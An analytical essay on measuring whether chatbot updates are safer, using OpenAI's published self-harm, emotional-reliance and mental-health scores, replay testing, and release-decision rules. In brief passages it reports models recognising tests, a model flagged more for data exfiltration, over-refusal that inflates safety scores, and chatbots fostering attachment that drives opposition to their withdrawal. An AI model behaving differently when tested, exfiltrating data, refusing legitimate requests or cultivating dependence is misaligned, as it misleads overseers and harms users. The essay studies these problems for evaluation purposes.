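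Their figures for self-harm show why a score on hard prompts is difficult to translate into a real rate:

| Version | Bad replies to challenging prompts | Bad replies in real use, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.1% | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.2% | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 3.7 |

For GPT-5.1, bad replies were about 1,300 times as common on the challenging prompts as in real use, but for GPT-5.4 they were about 350 times as common. Between the last two versions, the rate of bad replies fell by 72% on the challenging prompts and by about a quarter in real use.

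Replay was worse at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming the rates would stay the same. It also missed a large rise in emotional reliance, meaning replies that encourage unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. The previous version gave 12.6 such replies per 100,000, and replay forecast a slight fall to 10.6 for GPT-5.4. The actual rate was 32.1, about two and a half times the previous version's.

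The team attributes most of its largest errors to differences between the replay set-up and the live product, many of which it thinks engineers can fix. For GPT-5.4, a perfect copy of the live product would have reduced the largest error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5.

The tests can also give conflicting results for the same model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol's self-harm score rose from 0.917 to 0.945 on challenging prompts but fell from 0.868 to 0.856 with simulated users, while replay forecast no significant change. The mental health results were more consistent. The score with simulated users rose from 0.820 to 0.991, and replay forecast that bad replies would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%.

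Replay has the advantage that models seldom recognise it as a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations from traditional tests as tests, along with 5.4% of the real ones. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. This advantage may be shrinking, at least for coding. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a newer model's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 8.8% of replayed coding tasks, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic.

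Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 64% of comparisons, the replay correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more, so it is useful but much less predictive than recent private data.

### When a test finds no failures

The earlier calculation with 59 conversations gives a rule for tests with no failures. If the new version handles all n conversations correctly, the company can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, because at that rate a test would have no failures only about 5% of the time. After 1,000 conversations without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. If those conversations were all with adults, they would also be weak evidence about how the new version replies to teenagers.

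GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both had perfect scores on OpenAI's challenging prompts about extremism, yet the rate of bad replies in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000. Later models' scores on this test, such as 0.925, 0.962 and 0.981, are consistent with a set of 53 prompts. With so few prompts, even a perfect score rules out only failure rates above about 5.5%. In three of the six cases where challenging prompts failed to predict the direction of a large change, both models had perfect scores on extremism.

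Replay can use far more conversations, but some dangerous failures are so rare that it would still probably miss them. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of a million conversations would have a 90% chance of missing it.

One suggestion is to sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for it. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of conversations as sensitive, and the new version replies badly in 0.4% of those and 0.001% of the rest, or about 5 in 100,000 overall. A random sample of 100,000 would include about four bad replies in flagged conversations, too few to compare two versions usefully. If half the sample came from flagged conversations, it would include about 200. The company would then weight the two groups by their real shares to estimate the overall rate. But the sample would probably include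 at most one bad reply from an unflagged conversation, so the company would learn little about dangers the classifier misses.

Williams and colleagues also point to *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, by Jones and colleagues (2025), who extrapolate from small tests to much larger numbers of prompts. Their method estimates how likely each prompt is to make the model misbehave, then tracks how the highest of these probabilities rises as more prompts are tested. If this growth is regular, a company can forecast the highest probability among many more prompts than it has tested. The forecast assumes that future prompts come from the same mix as the tested ones.

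### What OpenAI had not measured before October 2025

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares it with the version from August on challenging prompts:

| Topic | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis or mania | 0.273 | 0.926 |
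| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Self-harm, user's intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |

The tests for the first two topics did not exist when OpenAI released the August version. When the company later ran them on that model, it gave unacceptable replies to 73% of the mental health prompts. None of the scores OpenAI had at release could have shown this. The model's self-harm score was already fairly high, so there was little sign of the problem there.

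The improvement was probably large, but these scores are likely to exaggerate it. OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models had handled badly, which favours any model that fails on different cases. *GPT 5.5 The System Card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same criticism of a later OpenAI test for factual errors, saying that conversations where users caught the old model making mistakes should give any new model a small advantage. OpenAI estimates more broadly that the October update reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%, compared with falls of 90% and 95% in failures on the two new tests.

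The update may also have made the model slightly less reliable about facts. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 factual questions, the rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52% and accuracy fell from 46% to 44%. If the answers before and after the update are independent, the rise is about 2.7 standard errors and the fall is about 1.8, so chance is less likely to explain the rise than the fall.

### New failures behind a better score

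A negative flip is a case that the old version handled well and the new one gets wrong. Suppose each version fails on 500 of 10,000 conversations, with only 100 failures in common. The versions are equally reliable overall. But if the company builds a test from the old version's 500 failures, the old version scores 0 and the new one scores 0.80, because it handles 400 of them correctly. The test includes none of the 400 negative flips.

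A fairer set of conversations doesn't remove the problem if the company looks only at the total, because

change in number passed = newly passed − newly failed

If the old version passes 900 of 1,000 prompts and the new one passes 930, the new version could fail anywhere from 0 to 70 of the prompts the old one passed. The same arithmetic gives only a range for the share of users harmed in an A/B test. But here the company can compare both versions' replies to the same prompt, so it can count the new failures directly.

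A company needs more than one reply per prompt to compare two versions of a chatbot properly, because a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time. If two identical versions each fail on every prompt 10% of the time, comparing one reply from each will show negative flips, where the old version passes and the new one fails, on about 9% of prompts. Running the old version twice gives a baseline for these accidental flips. The company can then generate several more replies to each prompt where the new version seems worse.

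Someone should also read the new failures, since a net gain of 30 could consist of 40 better answers about tax and 10 worse ones about suicide. Even a breakdown by type of failure can reveal problems that don't show in the total. When OpenAI replayed about 50,000 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Sol, a smaller relative of Astra, low-severity misbehaviour fell from 19.7% to 14.8% of tasks, but the model got more flags for exfiltration (sending data where it shouldn't go).

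### The August 2026 update

The version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in August 2026 was better than its predecessors in many ways. OpenAI reports that it made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of prompts, one of which consisted of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. On HealthBench Professional, a test based on clinicians' work, its score rose from 38.4 to 54.0 out of 100. But its self-harm score with simulated users fell, as described earlier, and so did its other two scores in these tests, compared with the June update it replaced:

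| Topic | GPT-5.5 Instant, original | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.996 | 0.981 | 0.991 | 0.981 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.965 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.961 |
| Self-harm | 0.839 | 0.852 | 0.967 | 0.901 |

The new model's self-harm score was well above that of the original GPT-5.5 Instant but well below that of the June update. The June update is the right baseline for a release decision because people would have kept using it if OpenAI had not released the new model.

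The other two scores fell by amounts that were not statistically significant, but the rate of bad replies on emotional reliance rose from 1.1% to 3.9%, a larger relative increase than for self-harm. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model released on the same day, scored 0.911 on self-harm and 0.965 on emotional reliance. Both models did worse than the June update, so a shared cause seems more likely than bad luck with one of them.

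These scores are per message, so they can understate how many conversations go wrong. If each reply in a ten-reply conversation fails independently, 28% of conversations contain at least one bad reply at a score of 0.967, and 65% do at a score of 0.901. The real shares are probably lower, because bad replies are likely to cluster in the same conversations.

The new model scored 0.934 on challenging prompts about self-harm, almost the same as the June update's 0.937. That test grades only the last reply in a fixed conversation, so the new weakness may appear mainly when a user keeps pressing and the model's earlier replies affect its later ones.

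### Why the online experiment may have looked different

OpenAI saw no large increase in bad replies about self-harm across all conversations in the online experiment, and such an increase would have been fairly easy to detect. Suppose the June update gave 5 bad replies about self-harm per 100,000, similar to the rates for earlier models. If the new model had tripled that rate, OpenAI would have had an 80% chance of noticing after grading about 160,000 independent replies from each version.

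But the simulated conversations may represent only a tiny part of real use. Suppose one reply in 10,000 comes from a conversation like them. If the rate of bad replies tripled in those conversations, from 3.3% to 9.9%, and stayed the same elsewhere, the overall rate of bad replies would rise only from 5 to about 5.7 per 100,000. Detecting that increase would require grading about 19 million replies from each version. The simulated and online results could then both be right, and the harm would fall on the few people whose conversations are most dangerous.

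Safeguards outside the model are another possible explanation. OpenAI runs its challenging-prompt tests, and probably its simulated conversations, without them. In October 2025, OpenAI described rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. If it still does this, some of the hardest conversations in the online experiment may not have reached the new model.

The June score may also have been unusually high. OpenAI uses these simulations to improve its models, so the June update may have improved more on the kinds of conversation they contain than it did with real users. A later model could then score lower without being more dangerous in practice. Recognising the test is a less convincing explanation for a lower score, because a model that suspects it is being tested would probably behave better.

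OpenAI could distinguish between some of these explanations by finding real conversations that resemble the simulated ones and having both versions reply to them. If the new version also does worse on these, the update causes real harm that the online average doesn't show. If it does equally well, the simulated users were probably unrealistic, or the weakness appears only over several turns.

### The models that followed

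OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in tests with simulated users on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. It also improved significantly on conversations where no single message reveals that someone may harm themselves or others. Its scores rose on all six tests for users under 18, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges.

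This is encouraging, but it doesn't settle what happened in August. In the Astra system card, the health scores OpenAI lists for GPT-5.6 Sol match those of the July version, which scored 0.856 on self-harm with simulated users. If the self-harm comparison also uses that version, Astra could have beaten it and still scored below the June update's 0.967. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released later in September, did not differ significantly from their GPT-5.6 counterparts on these tests. If each model only has to match the one before it, a decline in one update can carry over to the next.

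A model can also score higher on safety tests by refusing more requests, so OpenAI checks how often its models refuse harmless ones. It found that Astra did so less often than GPT-5.6 and handled harmful requests more safely. GPT-6 Luna scored high on resisting attempts to trick it into giving harmful answers, but OpenAI thinks some of those scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse, even when a request is legitimate. An unnecessary refusal can itself harm someone in distress, and a test that counts only policy violations would record it as a success.

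## Deciding whether to release when gains and harms fall on different people

A company that knows an update harms one segment of users and helps others still has to decide whether to release it. More data may not settle this, because people can agree on every number and still disagree about what to do. In an invented example, a chatbot has 10 million users, satisfaction is scored from 0 to 100, and all the figures are exact. A dangerous reply is one that could lead to someone's death, such as help with a suicide plan or a wrong dose of medicine.

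| Segment | Users | Satisfaction, old → new | Dangerous replies per week, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in distress | 100,000 | 40 → 35 | 20 → 30 |
| People with health problems | 400,000 | 60 → 66 | 60 → 20 |
| Other users | 9,500,000 | 70 → 72 | 0 → 0 |
| All users | 10,000,000 | 69.3 → 71.4 | 80 → 50 |

### Four rules for the same update

| Rule | What it finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
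| Maximise total benefit | 21.4 million points gained, 0.5 million lost | Release |
| Count changes for people in distress three times | 21.4 million points gained, 1.5 million lost | Release |
| No segment may lose more than 3 points | People in distress lose 5 | Keep the old version |
| No kind of dangerous reply may become more common | Help with suicide rises from 20 to 30 | Keep the old version |

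The best argument for maximising the total is that delaying an update also harms people. Each week of delay means 40 more dangerous replies to people with health problems, who are vulnerable too. OpenAI faced a similar choice in August 2026, when it released a model with much better health answers despite worse results in simulated conversations about self-harm. Another argument is that if each update harms different people, almost everyone benefits overall after many updates, so a user who didn't know which segment she would be in could reasonably choose maximising the total. That argument fails if the same people are harmed every time, which could easily happen when a company trains every update on the same satisfaction signals.

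Giving extra weight to the worse off reflects the idea that a point of satisfaction matters more to someone at 40 than to someone at 70. LinkedIn's inequality index reflects a similar preference. But other users outnumber people in distress by 99 to 1, so the company would have to give each distressed person's loss about 43 times the normal weight to reject the update under this rule. Few people would defend a weight that high for ordinary satisfaction. When the harmed group is very small, moderate extra weight seldom changes the decision.

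A margin protects small segments no matter how many other people gain. Its defenders argue that a company shouldn't add up 2-point gains until they outweigh someone else's 5-point loss. A margin set before the test is also harder to dismiss just before a launch. But people with health problems gain 6 points each, more than anyone in distress loses, and the margin doesn't count their gains. It protects people only against losses relative to the version already running. If the new version were already running and the company proposed switching back, the health segment would lose 6 points and the same margin would block the switch.

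The margin also depends on how the company draws its segments. If it combined the two vulnerable groups into one segment of 500,000 people, that segment's average would rise by 3.8 points and the update would pass.

The case for forbidding severe harm whatever the gain is that a later update can make up for a month of worse answers, but not for a death. In this example, dangerous replies fall from 80 to 50 overall, but one kind increases. A ban on any increase in the total would allow the update, while a ban on an increase in any one kind would block it. Someone might prefer the stricter ban because causing harm seems worse than failing to prevent it. That distinction is weak here because the company made both versions and is responsible for the old version's dangerous medical advice too.

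### Why satisfaction can't price a death

If the update killed all 100,000 people in distress, and the company recorded each death as a fall from 40 to 0, the lowest possible score, average satisfaction would still rise by 1.7 points. The deaths would subtract 4 million points, while other users' gains would add 21.4 million. In practice, only survivors could give ratings, so the measured average would be 71.8, higher than if everyone had lived.

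The company could score a death as minus a million points instead, but it couldn't use satisfaction data to check whether that number was right. It would have to decide how much risk of death is acceptable, as governments do when they choose how much to spend on safer roads. In the example, the update's net gain is 20.9 million points a week. If the update caused one additional death a year, releasing it would mean treating a death as less bad than 540 million people each going without a 2-point improvement for a week.

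Some people would accept that trade because most of us take small risks for convenience, such as driving to a restaurant. Others believe that no number of slightly better answers can outweigh a death. Even people who accept the comparison with driving have a reason to hesitate, because drivers benefit from the risk they take, whereas here people in distress would bear the additional risk and get worse answers as well.

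A reasonable policy is to set a limit on severe harm first, then use average satisfaction to choose among the versions that meet it. The limit cannot be zero risk, because the old version also gives dangerous replies, and even a rule against any increase needs a small margin, as in a non-inferiority test. If a segment's satisfaction falls by more than the margin set for it, the company can try to repair the update or keep that segment on the old version while releasing the update to everyone else.

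### Giving different users different versions

Suppose the company keeps the old version for people a classifier identifies as in distress. The classifier finds 90% of people in distress and wrongly includes 1% of everyone else. Average satisfaction rises by 2.11 points, compared with 2.09 after a full release. If the people it misses face the same risk as the people it finds, dangerous replies fall from 80 a week to about 41, compared with 50 after a full release. But if all ten of the additional replies about suicide go to people the classifier misses, this partial release prevents none of them.

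OpenAI has moved towards this kind of split. Its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says the company had historically specified one ideal behaviour for all users, then added protections for those it knew were under 18. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a separate default experience for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. In this version, the chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. It also reminds teenagers to take breaks, and parents with linked accounts can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable.

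The August 2026 model was significantly worse than its predecessor at avoiding gore and prohibited sexual content. OpenAI released it with an additional safeguard against graphic erotic content, and with tighter limits on sexual content and gore for users it believed to be under 18.

OpenAI's tests give some evidence of how well the model follows the stricter rules for teenagers. On difficult prompts about eating disorders, its score rose from 0.635 for the June update to 0.808, while its score on emotional reliance fell from 0.937 to 0.921. OpenAI found no statistically significant differences, which suggests that the tests were small. A score of 0.808 means that almost one in five replies to the eating disorder prompts did not meet the standard. These scores do not measure whether teenagers are better off.

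A company can also switch models in the middle of a conversation. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some conversations showing acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, even if the user had chosen another model. Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system switched models one message at a time and only temporarily. In an October document, OpenAI (2025) described a change that would send sensitive messages from people using non-reasoning models or the automatic setting to GPT-5 Instant, which could reply more quickly.

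The best evidence for such switching comes from clinicians who compared replies by GPT-4o and the October 2025 version of GPT-5. According to OpenAI, the newer model gave 39% fewer undesired replies in difficult conversations about mental health, 42% fewer about emotional reliance and 52% fewer about self-harm. The clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time. These are large improvements, but the clinicians didn't assess what happened to users afterwards or how an abrupt change of tone affects someone who is already upset.

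### The protests over GPT-4o

Some users strongly opposed being moved to the newer models. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users began protesting under the hashtag #keep4o within hours, and OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. By then, according to OpenAI (2026), only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day. If that means 0.1% of roughly 800 million people, about 800,000 people were still choosing it daily.

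Letting people keep an old version that encourages attachment has a drawback, because the most attached users are probably the most likely to keep it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which makes the attachment itself a safety concern.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts made under a protest hashtag over nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some users wrote that it had helped them through depression, and others mourned it as a dead friend. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post in protest are unlikely to represent users in general.

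But many protesters gave other reasons. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, used a language model to classify 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Among posts that made a specific demand, 21% opposed changes to the model's behaviour, including safety restrictions and switching between models. Of these, 39% argued that the alternatives were not good enough, 30% cited GPT-4o's style or the quality of its answers, and 12% cited trust or a relationship with it. Another 13% of the posts with demands objected to portrayals of users as addicted or delusional. Wu had not yet checked the demand labels against human judgement, so the exact shares are uncertain, but they suggest that dependence does not explain the whole protest.

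The protests show that attached users may oppose a change meant to protect them, but they don't show whether it did. People would probably object to losing a chatbot they loved whether it was harming or helping them. OpenAI could have learned more by withdrawing GPT-4o from a random half of its users a few weeks early, then asking both groups about their sleep, loneliness and time with other people.

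Withdrawing GPT-4o may also have moved some of the risk elsewhere. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people making their own replacements. Anyone who switches to a home-made version loses ChatGPT's safety routing and age checks. ChatGPT's rate of harmful replies could then fall partly because some of the people at risk are no longer in the data.

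### Objections to treating users differently

Many adults resent a company deciding which model they may talk to. One protester in Lai's study compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent taking away a child's plate. Overriding someone's choice is easiest to defend in an acute crisis, when the danger is serious and the person may want something different the next day, and much harder to defend when an adult simply prefers a warmer chatbot.

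Telling users about the switch would address part of their complaint. During the 2025 test, ChatGPT named the active model if someone asked, but The Decoder reported that it did not notify users of a switch. Lai found that posts mentioning a loss of choice were almost twice as likely as others to invoke users' rights (28% versus 15%), but not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. Giving users more choice might therefore reduce their anger about rights without easing their sense of loss.

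In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, Elgan (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that OpenAI knows how to make its chatbot less addictive but does so only for teenagers because adults' attachment is profitable. The profit motive is real, but the GPT-4o protests suggest another explanation, that many adults don't want the restrictions. OpenAI could let adults opt in to the same protections, which would help people who worry about their own use, but those who most need them may be the least likely to opt in.

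Any split by age or distress also puts some people in the wrong group. Let p be the chance that a user is a teenager, b the benefit of the stricter version to a teenager, and c its cost to an adult. The stricter version does more good than harm on average if p × b is larger than (1 − p) × c, or

p > c / (b + c)

If the stricter version helps a teenager nine times as much as it hurts an adult, the company should use it whenever the chance that the user is a teenager is above 10%. This supports OpenAI's choice to treat users of uncertain age as teenagers, even though that restricts many adults. But making the adult version more permissive increases the stricter version's benefit to teenagers, because a teenager wrongly treated as an adult is then exposed to more. OpenAI had planned an erotic "adult mode", and its advisers warned that minors would get around the protections, according to The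 Decoder. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that the company shelved the plan indefinitely in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors.

To protect vulnerable users separately, a company has to monitor private conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training that improved safe replies by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harming others. ChatGPT also carries safety summaries from one conversation to another, which OpenAI keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious safety concerns. These summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contain mistakes.

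The consequences can also go beyond the chatbot's replies. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that human reviewers might report imminent threats against others to the police, but that it was not reporting cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. The following month, it said it might involve the police in rare cases of acute distress among users under 18. If people expect this, some may stop mentioning their distress, and the system would then miss the people who most need to be found. Short retention and clear limits on who sees the summaries reduce this risk, but users have to trust that the company follows them.

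A company that protects the groups of users it monitors may shift harm to groups it doesn't monitor. In the invented case, engineers could reduce dangerous replies to people in distress by making the model refuse whenever someone mentions pain or fear. The distress figures would improve, but people with health problems would lose answers they need. OpenAI's safety summaries cover only self-harm and harm to others, so they would not help someone whose gambling or eating disorder was getting worse.

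Adding more monitored segments only partly solves this, since engineers can tune a model to those too. The company could also have a separate team check outcomes and user groups that the engineers don't know about in advance, and choose different ones for each update. Reviewing a random sample of all users' conversations can reveal harms the company isn't already checking for.
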